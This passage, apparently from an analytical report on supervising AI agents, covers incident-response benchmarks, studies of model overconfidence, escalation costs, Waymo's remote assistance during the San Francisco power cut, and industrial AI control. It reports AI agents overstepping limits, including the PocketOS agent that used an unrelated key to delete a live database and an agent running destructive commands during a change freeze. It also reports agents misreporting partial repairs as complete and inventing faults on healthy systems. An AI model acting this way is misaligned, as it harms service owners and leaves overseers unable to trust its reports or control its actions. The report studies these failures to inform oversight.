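Moving a familiar kind of fault to another application made little difference to performance, and three of the four combinations did slightly better. This is consistent with the route-finding models' good performance on unseen maps, and is evidence against simple recall, since the older problems had been public for longer.

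Agents had more trouble with the new faults. One of these faults resembles the web shop's second slowdown. In the hotel booking service, Clark and colleagues set programs to give up on a request after only 50 milliseconds and retry it up to 30 times. They then sent heavy traffic and briefly slowed the processors. Requests timed out, the retries added to the load, and the service stayed overloaded after the processors had recovered. In problems of this kind, agents usually found the application's part in the failure, but none identified both of the interacting causes. In one run, Codex found the shortage of resources but dismissed the retry settings as a side effect.

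Another new fault made a disk return occasional read errors. Every agent blamed the application's handling of errors, and none checked the disk.

This supports the premise, but the comparison has three weaknesses. First, "new" here means absent from older benchmarks. Engineers have long dealt with failing disks and retry storms, and both appear in published work, so the models had probably read about them. Second, the new faults may be harder in themselves, because they involve hardware or several causes at once. Third, each figure is based on only 39 runs, three for each of 13 problems. Claude Code scored 28.2% on the new faults without background noise but 48.7% with it, which is close to its 52.0% on the older problems. Noise can hardly have made the new faults easier, so much of the difference between the two scores is probably due to chance.

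### How often incidents are new

The premise that real infrastructure keeps producing unfamiliar problems depends on how often such problems occur. The web shop example used an invented figure of one incident in ten. None of the benchmarks discussed here measures the real rate, and counting the unusual faults in a benchmark would not reveal it, because the designers chose which faults to include.

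Published records show what kinds of things go wrong. Tian and colleagues based their mix of faults on Ghosh and colleagues' study of serious incidents at one large cloud provider in 2020 and 2021.

| Cause | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Bug in the code | 27.0% |
| Failure of another service it depends on | 16.4% |
| Infrastructure | 15.8% |
| Deployment error | 13.2% |
| Configuration bug | 12.5% |
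| Database or network | 10.5% |
| Authentication | 4.6% |

These categories recur, but they don't show whether a given incident was new. Nobody has seen the exact bug in last week's code before, but its type may be familiar. Tian and colleagues sort the code and configuration defects they introduce into a handful of types, such as a limit set too low or two programs that expect the same data in different formats. Code and configuration bugs cause 39.5% of the incidents in the study. Such faults will keep arising as long as companies keep changing their software, so the premise is plausible for new settings and new details.

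It is less clear how often an incident requires a new combination of ideas or a new strategy. If a recent change caused the fault, undoing the change may restore the service even when nobody understands the bug. Undoing a recent change could also end the web shop's second slowdown.

Past incidents also contain some useful information about later ones. Tran and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2 to predict causes and repairs from the reports they had collected, with and without the five most similar earlier incidents as examples. The examples made predicted causes slightly closer in meaning to the real ones and helped more consistently with repairs. This suggests that not every incident is wholly new, but the models may also have learned from the examples how such reports are worded. The scores measure similarity of text, so a prediction can score well by resembling the official explanation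 and still name the wrong cause.

A company with good records could measure the rate directly. For each incident, an engineer would note whether an earlier one had the same cause and whether an earlier repair would have worked. The two answers would often differ, and the second is more useful for deciding whether an agent needs a supervisor.

### What injected faults leave out

Somebody has to think of a fault before putting it into a benchmark, so every injected fault has a known cause and, in a well-built test, a known repair. Tian and colleagues include a fault in their catalogue only if it reliably produces the intended failure and the system recovers afterwards. Fu and colleagues require a reference solution that passes. Nobody could score the results without such rules, but they exclude failures that nobody foresaw, that happen only once, or that engineers never fully explain. Premise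 2 is mainly about these failures.

*DiagDBench* (2026) tests agents on database faults, some built from manuals and others reproducing incidents from companies' diagnosis records. Agents still had persistent difficulties with it. Reproducing past incidents includes causes that a designer might not have invented, but only if somebody has already diagnosed them.

The test environments also differ from live services. The applications in SRE-Marathon have between 11 and 41 services, and their code is public, so models may have seen it in training. An engineer at the web shop can ask the pricing team what it changed on Tuesday, but an agent in these tests has no colleagues to ask and usually starts without the history that regular staff know. Its mistakes also don't cause real customers to lose orders.

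Few of the tests include false alarms, although leaving the system alone is often the right decision on a real service. Every task in Incident-Arena has a real fault, so an agent is never wrong to intervene. Fu and colleagues note that another benchmark, ORCA-bench, includes 195 cases in which nothing is broken.

Some of these differences make the tests easier than real operations, and others make them harder. A real web shop doesn't have sixty faults in an hour, and its owner could give an agent wider permissions and better notes than the researchers did. An agent that scores 64% on a benchmark therefore won't necessarily resolve 64% of a company's incidents. Results on injected faults are more useful for finding weaknesses, such as declaring a partial repair complete, which an operator can then look for when an agent works on a real service.

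## Knowing when to stop and when to ask for help

In Incident-Arena, agents often declared a repair complete when it was not. When this happens, nobody calls an engineer and the service stays broken. This is an example of Premise 3, that AI systems do not reliably notice when a problem is beyond their ability.

### The price of a wrong estimate

An agent with a repair ready can apply it or escalate the case to an engineer. Suppose the repair will work with probability p, a failed repair costs L, and asking an engineer costs h. Acting alone has an expected loss of (1 − p) × L, so the agent should do it only if

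(1 − p) × L < h, or equivalently p > 1 − h/L.

If a botched database repair would cost the web shop $100,000 in lost orders and waking an engineer costs $200 in pay and delay, the agent should go ahead only if p, the probability that the repair works, is above 99.8%. If the worst outcome were a needless restart costing $500, anything above 60% would be enough.

Now suppose the agent puts p at 99.9% when the true figure is 98%. It expects acting alone to cost $100 on average, half the price of asking, so it goes ahead. The real expected loss is $2,000, ten times the price of asking. The agent applied the rule correctly but made the wrong choice because its estimate was off by less than two percentage points. The shop handles 180 familiar incidents a year, so it would almost certainly discover the error within a year, but only through a $100,000 failure. Showing that an agent exceeds 99.8%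 would take about 1,500 repairs without a failure, or more than eight years at that rate.

The rule assumes the engineer always succeeds. If the engineer succeeds with probability q, the expected cost of asking is h + (1 − q) × L, and asking is worthwhile only when q − p is greater than h/L. In this example, the engineer's chance of success has to exceed the agent's by more than 0.2 percentage points.

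Calibration is how closely a system's confidence matches how often it is right. If an agent is well calibrated, nine in ten of the repairs it rates at 90% will work. To measure this, researchers usually group predictions by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and success rate across the groups. But as *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) points out, a system that always states its average success rate is perfectly calibrated, yet its estimates don't show which cases will fail. A useful system must also give higher estimates for repairs that work than for those that don't, which researchers call discrimination.

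Suppose two calibrated agents both succeed at 98% of repairs on average. One gives every repair a 98% chance of success, while the other gives 99.95% for nine repairs in ten and 80.45% for the rest. Both follow the rule, and the table compares them with an agent that never asks.

| | Calls to an engineer per 100 repairs | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never asks | 0 | $200,000 |
| Always states 98% | 100 | $20,000 |
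| Tells risky repairs from safe ones | 10 | $6,500 |

The agent that always states 98% is safe but wakes somebody every time, so the owner might as well have no agent.

### How well models predict their own failures

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to write small programs. A success earned a dollar and a failure cost a dollar, so a model should have accepted a contract only if its chance of success was above 50%. They chose the tasks so that each model could solve about half, and they told the model after each contract it accepted whether it had succeeded.

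Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. Some, notably the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5, became more selective and earned more, mostly because they turned down more work overall rather than because they got better at spotting the contracts they would fail. The models' choices were still roughly rational given their own estimates, like those of the web shop's agent, which followed the rule with a wrong value of p.

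Most models' estimates distinguished solvable tasks from unsolvable ones better than chance. In another experiment, with longer programming tasks, Barkan and colleagues asked for a new estimate after every step. The Claude models became more overconfident as they worked, and models that reason at length did no better than the others. Such reasoning had to be switched off in the contract experiment, because a model could otherwise have solved the task before giving its estimate.

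*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) used 100 harder tasks, each requiring changes to several files of a real program. One copy of a model did the work, and a second copy inspected the result and estimated the probability that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
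| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

These estimates barely distinguished successes from failures. For a randomly chosen success and failure, the reviewing copy rated the success higher 51% to 58% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Estimates made before any work began did slightly better, at 53% to 64%, but with only 100 tasks the difference may be chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution raises the reviewer's estimate and leads it to give less weight to the task's difficulty.

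Doubts that arose during the work were no more useful. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate of its chance of success was 58% a quarter of the way through a task and 17% at three quarters, below its real success rate. The estimate fell at least as much on tasks the model went on to solve as on those it failed. An agent that called an engineer whenever its confidence dropped would therefore be just as likely to hand over a task it was about to solve as one it was about to fail.

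Asking the reviewer to look for bugs helped somewhat, reducing the share of failed solutions it rated at 70% or higher from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the request lowered the estimates for good and bad work equally, and a simple statistical correction to the original estimates would have improved calibration more.

The reviewers in this experiment could read the code but not run it. The web shop's agent has an advantage because it can load a page and measure the delay. But the agents in Incident-Arena could run tests too, and they still declared most of their partial repairs complete.

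An agent may also fail to notice that it lacks information only a person can supply. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) removes facts from programming and database tasks, or makes the instructions contradictory, and gives the agent a tool for asking a human. With complete information, models solved 75% to 89% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide when to ask, they solved 4% to 24%. Each task had several of these problems, so an agent could ask a good question about one and still fail. The drop therefore overstates how poorly the models judged when to ask.

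Training can improve this judgement. *HiL-Bench* reports that rewarding well-chosen questions made a mid-sized model better at asking. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026), a small model playing text games received rewards when its confidence matched its eventual results. Its early estimates became useful for sorting tasks, with no loss in performance. It learned to predict which tasks it tends to fail, but not which attempts were going wrong. That could help the web shop decide which incidents to give to an engineer from the start, but it wouldn't warn anyone that a routine repair had gone badly.

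Premise 3 therefore holds well for the models in these studies. None of them is as recent as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, and the next generation may do better. However, Barkan and colleagues found that newer and larger models generally did not have better estimates, except in the Claude family.

### When nothing is broken

The escalation rule omits the option of doing nothing, which is the right choice when an alarm is false. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 troubleshooting cases on emulated computer networks. In 72 of them, a user reports a fault but the network is healthy. For example, one user complains that a stable connection drops out at random for a few seconds. The agent investigates, then states whether there is a fault and how to fix it.

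The three agents diagnosed real faults well, even when the report named the wrong device. On healthy networks, they announced a fault in 11% to 24% of the runs in which they gave an answer. They had usually found evidence against the reported problem, but they kept searching until they found a harmless oddity in the network and presented it as the cause. Claude Code did this least often and an agent called SADE most often. Both ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, but SADE also had guides to families of faults, which, according to Tseng and colleagues, gave it more things to blame.

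The wording of the report made a large difference. Agents handled confident but mistaken users about as well as the standard reports, because those users named an address or a device that the agent could check. When the user sounded unsure and gave no such details, the agents invented faults more often, at an average rate of 47%. Nobody can fully disprove a dropout that supposedly happens at random, and a careful engineer might also hesitate to close the case. The agents only proposed repairs, but an agent with permission to carry them out would be changing a system that worked.

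### Tane and Hochstein on agents as first responders

In August 2026 two people who write about running software disagreed in public about how far to trust an agent's decision to call for help. Boris Tane, in *On-Call Is Now Theatre* (2026), proposed that agents answer the alerts. He argues that companies set their alert thresholds high because each alert may wake an engineer, and so they miss early signs of trouble. An agent can look at every small irregularity at hardly any cost. It would dismiss false alarms, investigate the rest, fix what it can and page a person only for something "genuinely novel", with the evidence already collected. Tane has a commercial interest in the idea because he is building a product to do this.

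Lorin Hochstein replied the next day in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming* (2026). He expects some companies to follow Tane's advice and their agents to fix many incidents. He worries about complex incidents that the agents can't fix. They may try a repair that makes matters worse, then try another, instead of handing the incident over to an engineer. The engineer then gets involved late, when the agents call for help or somebody notices the damage, and may have to work against agents that are still making changes.

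Hochstein bases part of his argument on Ashby's law, a principle from cybernetics. As he uses it, the law is that a control system must be more complex to handle more conditions. A thermostat that can only switch a heater on and off can warm a cold room but can't cool a hot one. The fixed table of responses in SRE-Marathon was similarly limited. An AI agent can handle far more conditions because it is far more complex, but people find complex systems hard to predict. An engineer who takes over from a table only has to understand the shop, while one who takes over from an agent must also understand the agent and everything it has changed.

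The law explains why late hand-overs would be so hard to deal with, but not how often they will happen. A small extension of the escalation rule shows what that depends on. Suppose the agent tries first and calls an engineer if it fails, and let D be the damage it does before the engineer takes over. On average this costs

(1 − p) × (D + h),

compared with h for asking at once. With p at 90% and h at $200, a harmless attempt costs $20 on average, so it makes sense to let the agent try. Once a failed attempt does more than $1,800 of damage, asking first is cheaper. Tane's proposal works if D is small and the agent notices that it has failed. Hochstein expects D to be large in exactly the incidents that matter most.

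The benchmarks partly support Hochstein. In SRE-Marathon, some agents left customers worse off than if nobody had intervened. But that test used cheaper models, and his scenario is still a forecast. Tane's proposal is also more cautious than its title suggests. An engineer still approves or rejects any repair that changes the code. He recommends starting with the alert that everybody ignores, giving the agent read-only access to data, and comparing its conclusions with the engineers' for two weeks. That trial is cheap and safe, but the alert is probably also the most familiar one, so the trial would barely test whether the agent recognises something new.

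According to Anthropic's *Claude on call*, Claude is the first responder when the company's system for testing and releasing code fails. It typically posts its first analysis about 14 minutes after an incident opens. Written rules help it decide whether to wake somebody. For example, a rule might require a page if errors stay above 2% for more than five minutes outside a planned release, which works even if Claude misjudges how well it understands the problem. Claude usually delivers its repair as a proposed code change, which the engineer on duty reviews before it takes effect. Anthropic is describing its own product, and it doesn't report how often Claude failed to wake somebody when it should have.

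### Doing more than anyone asked

The mistakes discussed so far are factual, such as misjudging whether a repair will work or whether anything is broken. An agent can also be right about a repair but lack permission to make it. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats this as a matter of authorisation, since people rarely list everything an agent must not touch. Agents sometimes violate even the limits people do state. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes how a coding agent from the company Replit ran destructive commands on a live system during an explicit freeze on changes. Better calibration about whether a command will work would not prevent such a violation.

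The two problems often occur together. An engineer may tell an agent to "delete the old one" when three items fit that description. The agent cannot tell which one is meant, and it oversteps if it picks one without asking. Ji, Zhang and colleagues studied this in *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), using 69 routine tasks in running software, such as deleting an old version or undoing a release. They wrote 32 instructions for each task, varying how clearly the action and the target were stated and how much damage a mistake could do. Software then checked what the agent had changed.

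Depending on the combination of agent and model, the agent broke at least one boundary in 27.0% to 46.3% of all runs, by changing the wrong object or doing more than the task required. Excluding runs in which it asked a question, declined or did nothing effective, the share was 55.8% to 67.8%.

Unclear targets reduced performance the most. When the instruction identified the object exactly, 67.9% of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within bounds, compared with 8.6% when the description was vaguest. Agents acted almost as often when a mistake would spread to shared or live systems (64.0% of runs) as when it would stay contained (65.5%). An agent that followed the escalation rule would need much more certainty before risking the larger loss, but these agents behaved as if the loss, L, were the same in both cases.

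The harness influenced how often agents asked questions. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's own harness but only 10.5% in another. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness makes asking easier.

These figures come from deliberately vague instructions, fairly small models and a setting without human confirmation, so they are not error rates for ordinary work. *SNARE* (2026) reports unauthorised actions on 19.51% of harmless tasks, but this is not an ordinary error rate either, because it searched for scenarios that would provoke such actions. The agents' strong tendency to act, with little attention to how bad the result could be, does carry over to ordinary work.

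### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026 an agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings. The founder, Jeremy Crane, described the incident to IBM's news site, as Aquino reports in *How to manage AI agents without wrecking your business* (2026). The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. It was doing a routine job in a staging environment, a separate copy of the service for testing, when a login credential didn't match.

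The agent decided to solve this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. It searched for an access key and found one in a file unrelated to the job. Crane had created that key to manage web addresses and, according to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, did not know it also allowed deletions. Railway's system carried out the command without asking for confirmation. It removed the live data and the backups stored in the same place, and the whole episode took nine seconds.

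Customers were arriving at rental firms that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS had a backup, but it was three months old, so staff began rebuilding reservations from payment records, calendars and emails, according to NDTV's *Startup Founder Claims Claude AI Agent Wiped Company's Database* (2026). Crane later confirmed that the missing data had been recovered.

When asked to explain itself, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment and had not checked. A model produces an explanation like this after the event, so it is weak evidence of why the agent ran the command. The agent's actions are clearer, though most of the published account comes from Crane. The agent was wrong about what the command would delete, and a well-calibrated agent might have stopped to check. This agent would have exceeded its task even if it had deleted only the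 staging copy, because nobody had asked it to delete anything or to use that key, and its instructions told it not to run destructive commands without a request.

### Supervision for capable agents

Better agents would solve only part of this problem. They would make fewer wrong guesses about what a command does, but p is only the probability that a repair works and doesn't cover whether the agent has permission to make it. Even if an agent were certain that undoing the pricing team's change would fix the web shop's second slowdown, it would still need the team's consent.

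A more capable agent also has more ways to overstep. A weak agent gets stuck on a faulty credential, but the agent at PocketOS could find another key and write a working command. In the study by Ji and colleagues, the combination that used DeepSeek-v4 had the most correct and properly limited actions but also the most violations, because it acted more often than the others and almost never asked.

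Agents under test in 2026 accessed outside systems without authorisation. Hochstein sees this less as a mistake than as agents pursuing their goals in ways no reasonable colleague would. He expects stronger models to be harder to predict. If he is right, owners can't assume that an agent skilled at a task will stay within the limits people take for granted.

Deleting a storage volume is a standard operation, and so are the tasks that Ji and colleagues chose. Unauthorised action is therefore a reason for supervision separate from novelty, and it would remain even if agents could solve every unfamiliar incident.

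Technical limits can replace some of that supervision. A key that only managed web addresses would have saved PocketOS's database, and so would a block on deletions. Ji and colleagues recommend enforcing such limits outside the agent, where they hold whatever the model does. But an agent that repairs live databases needs some dangerous permissions, and a block on all deletions would stop the necessary ones too, so somebody with authority has to decide on the exceptions. Ji and colleagues advise keeping a person in the loop for changes to shared systems such as traffic routing and server capacity, where 60% to 77% of all runs in their study went beyond the authorised scope.

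The person who receives the agent's request has to read it properly, which people don't always do, and decide before the agent acts. Watching was not enough at PocketOS. Crane was watching from his computer when the agent deleted the database, but he still did not know what had happened when texts about failing systems reached his phone.

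## Vehicles, power grids and industrial plants

Driverless cars work under limits on where and when they may drive, just as a block on deletions would have limited what the agent at PocketOS could do. The stated conditions under which an automated system may run are called its operational design domain. For a car, they can include particular roads, speeds, hours and kinds of weather.

### Stated limits and learned ones

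To carry passengers in driverless cars in California, a company must submit a statement and a map of its domain, which the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) must have approved. The DMV also publishes a description of each company's domain, as the driverless-taxi company Waymo (2026) notes in a filing to the state's Public Utilities Commission. A training distribution has no such document because it results from whatever data the developers collected, and even they may not know exactly where the distribution ends.

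A regulator can also abruptly restrict where an AI system may operate. In November 2026 the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in every city where it had them. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) describes two incidents behind the ban. On 5 November three of the cars drove into a construction zone, and a day later another car tried to get past police vehicles that were slowing traffic. The DMV cited an "imminent hazard", while Waymo said that the construction-zone encounters had caused no collisions or injuries. The ban withdrew permission to use the freeways, though the software was presumably as capable of driving on them as before.

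The opposite mismatch, in which a system can't handle a situation inside its approved domain, is more dangerous. Before the ban, the cars were allowed to drive on freeways but could still handle construction zones badly.

A person or system also has to notice when a condition no longer holds. This is easy when a car reaches the edge of its map but harder when a road is flooded. In May 2026 Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 vehicles after one drove into a flooded road in San Antonio. The company updated the software but later had to pause service in Atlanta when another car did the same. In November several cars got stuck on flooded streets in San Francisco, and Waymo paused service there until the roads and the forecast improved, according to Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

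The web shop's owner could also define a domain for the agent, for example by letting it act alone only when a single alert is open and the latest backup is less than an hour old. Software can check both conditions. A rule limiting the agent to familiar incidents would be much harder to enforce, because somebody would first have to recognise the unfamiliar ones.

### How a driverless taxi gets help

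Waymo's driverless cars can request help from staff elsewhere, an arrangement known as remote assistance. This is escalation rather than live monitoring. According to Waymo's February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey, nobody continuously watches a car or a group of cars. A car sends a request when a situation is ambiguous, even if it could confidently proceed, and the next available agent with the right training receives it.

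Waymo's remote agents may check whether a car is clean or suggest a path around an obstacle. They give information or advice but can't steer, accelerate or brake. The car's software can reject the advice, and in the great majority of cases it resolves the question before an answer arrives. Answers take seconds on average. A senior team in the United States handles collisions and talks to the police. Waymo's one tool that comes close to remote driving would let this team move a stopped car onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but the company says it has never used the tool outside training. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour.

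*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a 2026 report from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, is based on answers from the seven companies he questioned. All seven gave assurances that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but the report cites an incident that casts doubt on this. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote agent had given it incorrect information. The car had correctly requested help, and the human agent's answer caused the mistake.

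Waymo says in *Advice not control* (2026) that it has about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. The ratio may have changed since February, the date of that figure, when the company provided over 400,000 rides a week. By September it was providing about 357,000 a week in California alone, according to Hubbard's calculation from the regulator's data in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026).

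Outsiders don't know how often the cars request help, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey. Waymo argues in its letter that the raw number of requests says little about performance, since the cars resolve most of them on their own. That is a fair objection, but the company could instead publish how many requests needed an answer. It does say that requests per mile have fallen over time.

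A simple calculation shows why so few people can be enough, and when they stop being enough. Suppose each of 3,000 cars needs an agent 1% of the time, independently of the others. On average 30 agents are busy, with a standard deviation of about 5.4. Having all 70 busy would be more than seven standard deviations above the average, so a car would practically never have to wait. Now suppose one event makes 800 of the cars need an agent 10% of the time. The number of agents required becomes

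800 × 0.10 + 2,200 × 0.01 = 102.

The 70 agents can't keep up, so the queue grows until the event ends or cars stop requesting help. These percentages are invented, but the same problem occurred in San Francisco about two months before Waymo published those staffing figures.

### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But some cars sent a request to a remote agent to confirm that they could go, and stood still until somebody answered. Waymo had introduced these confirmations out of caution in its early days, and they had worked in smaller power cuts, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

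The timeline below combines Waymo's filing and the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written on behalf of the city's transport and emergency services.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Some traffic lights are dark, and Waymo's cars are coping |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Confirmation requests rise far above their usual level, and answers slow down |
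| About 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends its ride service |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives the largest number of reports about stranded cars |

Suspending the service stopped new rides but didn't clear the cars already on the streets. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in which the car met the regulator's definition of being unable to proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. People had to retrieve the others, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county transportation authority. SFCTA also reports over 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which must be a count of stops, because only 829 cars were in the area during those hours.

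The 1,593 stops are a poor measure of the harm. Waymo says some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion, and that it can't always tell afterwards whether a car needed help. A three-minute stop also counts the same as an hour-long one. At a public hearing in March 2026, the company declined to disclose how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

The city recorded 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car stopped an ambulance on its way to a call, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire engine. The shortage of people affected Waymo's emergency hotline as well as remote assistance. Dispatchers called the hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the line, mostly on hold, including one call of 53 minutes.

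The power cut also brought the city's dispatchers about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day, and firefighters had to rescue people from lifts. Even so, the city counted at least four incidents in which first responders moved stranded cars, while Waymo knew of two. The city acknowledges that its records were not meant for evaluating driverless cars and that it can't cleanly separate their effects from those of the power cut. It also thinks it has undercounted, because its staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

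The number of cars that met dark traffic lights at the same time was the only new part of what Waymo called a "novel challenge" in its filing. The cars already had a rule for dark lights. The confirmation rule had been designed for a smaller fleet, and nobody had adjusted it. The cars could handle most of the crossings, and much of the trouble came from waiting for a supervisor. This differs from the common explanation for human supervision, in which the machine fails on a novel problem and the supervisor rescues it.

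The escalation rule in the previous section assumed that asking for help always causes the same delay. When requests queue, the delay depends on how many other cars are waiting for help. A confirmation that takes a few seconds on a quiet day can take several minutes during a power cut, and everyone behind the car has to wait too. If a car's escalation rule doesn't account for this, the car will request help too often when help is scarcest.

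Waymo has made changes since its robotaxis stalled during a December power outage in San Francisco. An alert now warns the company when cars suddenly send more requests for help with dark traffic lights. Staff can also mark a region as having a power cut so that cars there don't have to ask a human agent about each dark light, Waymo's director of product management said at a hearing described in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026). This gives the cars more information but less supervision, and how safe that is depends on how often an agent's answer used to prevent a mistake.

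It also leaves open what a car should do when it needs help and nobody answers. One car can usually stop safely at a crossing, but hundreds of stationary cars can block emergency services. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, says that a truck whose request goes unanswered would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo likewise says its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with its staff. Markey's office objects that such plans assume a car can get off the road without advice, even though it may have requested help because its software couldn't work out how to proceed.

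Losing contact is a realistic danger, since the December power cut also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). An earthquake could damage roads and networks far more. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous technology at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco wants operators to write emergency plans suited to the size of their fleets and to test those plans in exercises with the city.

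A supervisor in every car would avoid the queue. Tesla (2026) told the same regulator that its cars in San Francisco, which had driver-assistance software and a human driver at the wheel, completed all their rides that day without interruption. The drivers could look at the crossing and decide when to go. However, Tesla is a competitor and has an interest in making this comparison, and paying a driver for each car removes much of the reason for automating it.

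An average safety record would not have revealed the problem either. Waymo told Markey in its letter that, over 127 million miles, its cars' rate of serious-injury crashes was 90% lower than that of human drivers in the same areas. If that is right, the cars prevent a great deal of harm on ordinary days. But the figure counts only crashes, so it leaves out a car that holds up an ambulance without crashing.

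### Cooling, chemical plants and grids

Some industrial machines already run under AI control with much less human help. In 2016 Google was using a machine-learning system from its AI laboratory DeepMind to recommend settings for the cooling equipment in its data centres, and staff decided whether to apply them. Vetting the recommendations took a lot of effort, and in 2018 Google and DeepMind described a newer version that applied the settings itself.

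Every five minutes, this system collected readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose those that would use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. It discarded settings whose effects it could not predict with enough confidence. The data centre's own control software checked the chosen settings against the operators' limits before applying them. If anything went wrong, conventional controls took over, and staff could switch the AI off at any time. The companies reported average energy savings of about 30%, though they gave up some savings for safety by keeping the system within a narrower range than the equipment allowed.

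This was possible because the task was narrow, other software enforced hard limits, sensors measured the result continually, and the fallback was safe. The fallback is the clearest contrast with the taxis. When the AI hands back control of a cooling system, the conventional controls keep the building cool while somebody investigates, whereas a taxi that stops in the middle of a crossing becomes an obstacle. Temperature in a large building also tends to change slowly enough for a bad setting to be corrected, while a driving error may have to be corrected within a second or two.

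In early 2022 the Japanese companies Yokogawa and JSR let a reinforcement learning system control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points, at a chemical plant for 35 days. The system had to keep the product within specification and the liquid levels within bounds, both of which instruments can measure. The trial is good evidence that AI can run one well-understood piece of equipment, but 35 days is too short to show what happens in rare emergencies.

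Electricity grids have relied on automation that acts without human approval for much longer. Supply has to match demand from second to second, and protective relays disconnect a faulty line far faster than an operator could. These relays follow fixed rules that engineers can test in advance, whereas an AI model learns its behaviour from data. AI can help a grid operator without controlling any equipment. In April 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 American states and Washington, D.C., announced a project with Google to process applications from new power plants faster. Engineers have time to find a mistake in that work before it affects anyone's electricity.

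In December 2025 the American cybersecurity agency CISA, its Australian counterpart and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment, such as pumps, valves and switches. The guidance asks operators to understand the risks of AI, consider whether they need it for a given task, test it continually, and build in oversight and safe ways to fail. It leaves people responsible for safety and advises against letting language models make safety decisions. It also tells operators to include AI in their incident response plans. Where one person supervises many machines, such a plan would have to cover all of them needing help at once.

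## What human supervisors can and cannot supply

Premise 4 of the common explanation is that human supervisors notice when an AI system can't handle a problem and can solve it themselves. During the San Francisco power cut, Waymo's remote staff fell behind even though most of the questions were probably easy. Even with plenty of time, a supervisor can miss an error or lack the practice to fix it. But people also contribute things that don't require them to be better at the task than the AI system.

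### What people add

An engineer working on the web shop's second slowdown may know that the shop promised its customers prompt discounts, even if nobody wrote this down for the agent. She can call the pricing team and ask what undoing its change would affect. She may have the authority to accept late discounts for one evening, or know who does. If the decision turns out badly, the owner can hold her accountable.

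The agent may have diagnosed the fault just as well. The owner could narrow the gap by writing down the shop's promises and letting the agent message other teams, but people would still have to be willing to deal with it. Meta ran into this problem in 2026 when its assistant Muse made telephone calls. One employee complained that his insurance company kept hanging up when it heard an AI, according to The Business Times' *Meta testing a ‘human concierge’ for its new personal AI agent, Muse*. Meta then made human callers available to half of its employees. A vice-president wrote in an internal post that human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98% in some tests. She said only that the rate for AI calls was lower, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

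Booking a haircut by telephone is a familiar task, but when a business refuses to talk to a machine, better reasoning won't help much. A human caller succeeds partly because they are human. The contractors also caused new problems. One made a racist remark while negotiating an employee's bill, and staff worried that private information would leak to call centres. The vice-president admitted that Meta should have disclosed the arrangement before testing it, and said the company had withdrawn the feature for now.

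Google had relied on people in a similar way for Duplex, its earlier calling system. Shivam recounts that in 2019 a person started roughly a quarter of the calls, and the AI needed human help with 15% of the calls it started. People were therefore involved in about 36% of all calls.

### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder for people. She wrote mainly about industrial plants, where operators watched automatic controls and took over when something went wrong. Designers automate the tasks they understand well enough and leave the operator with an arbitrary collection of remaining tasks.

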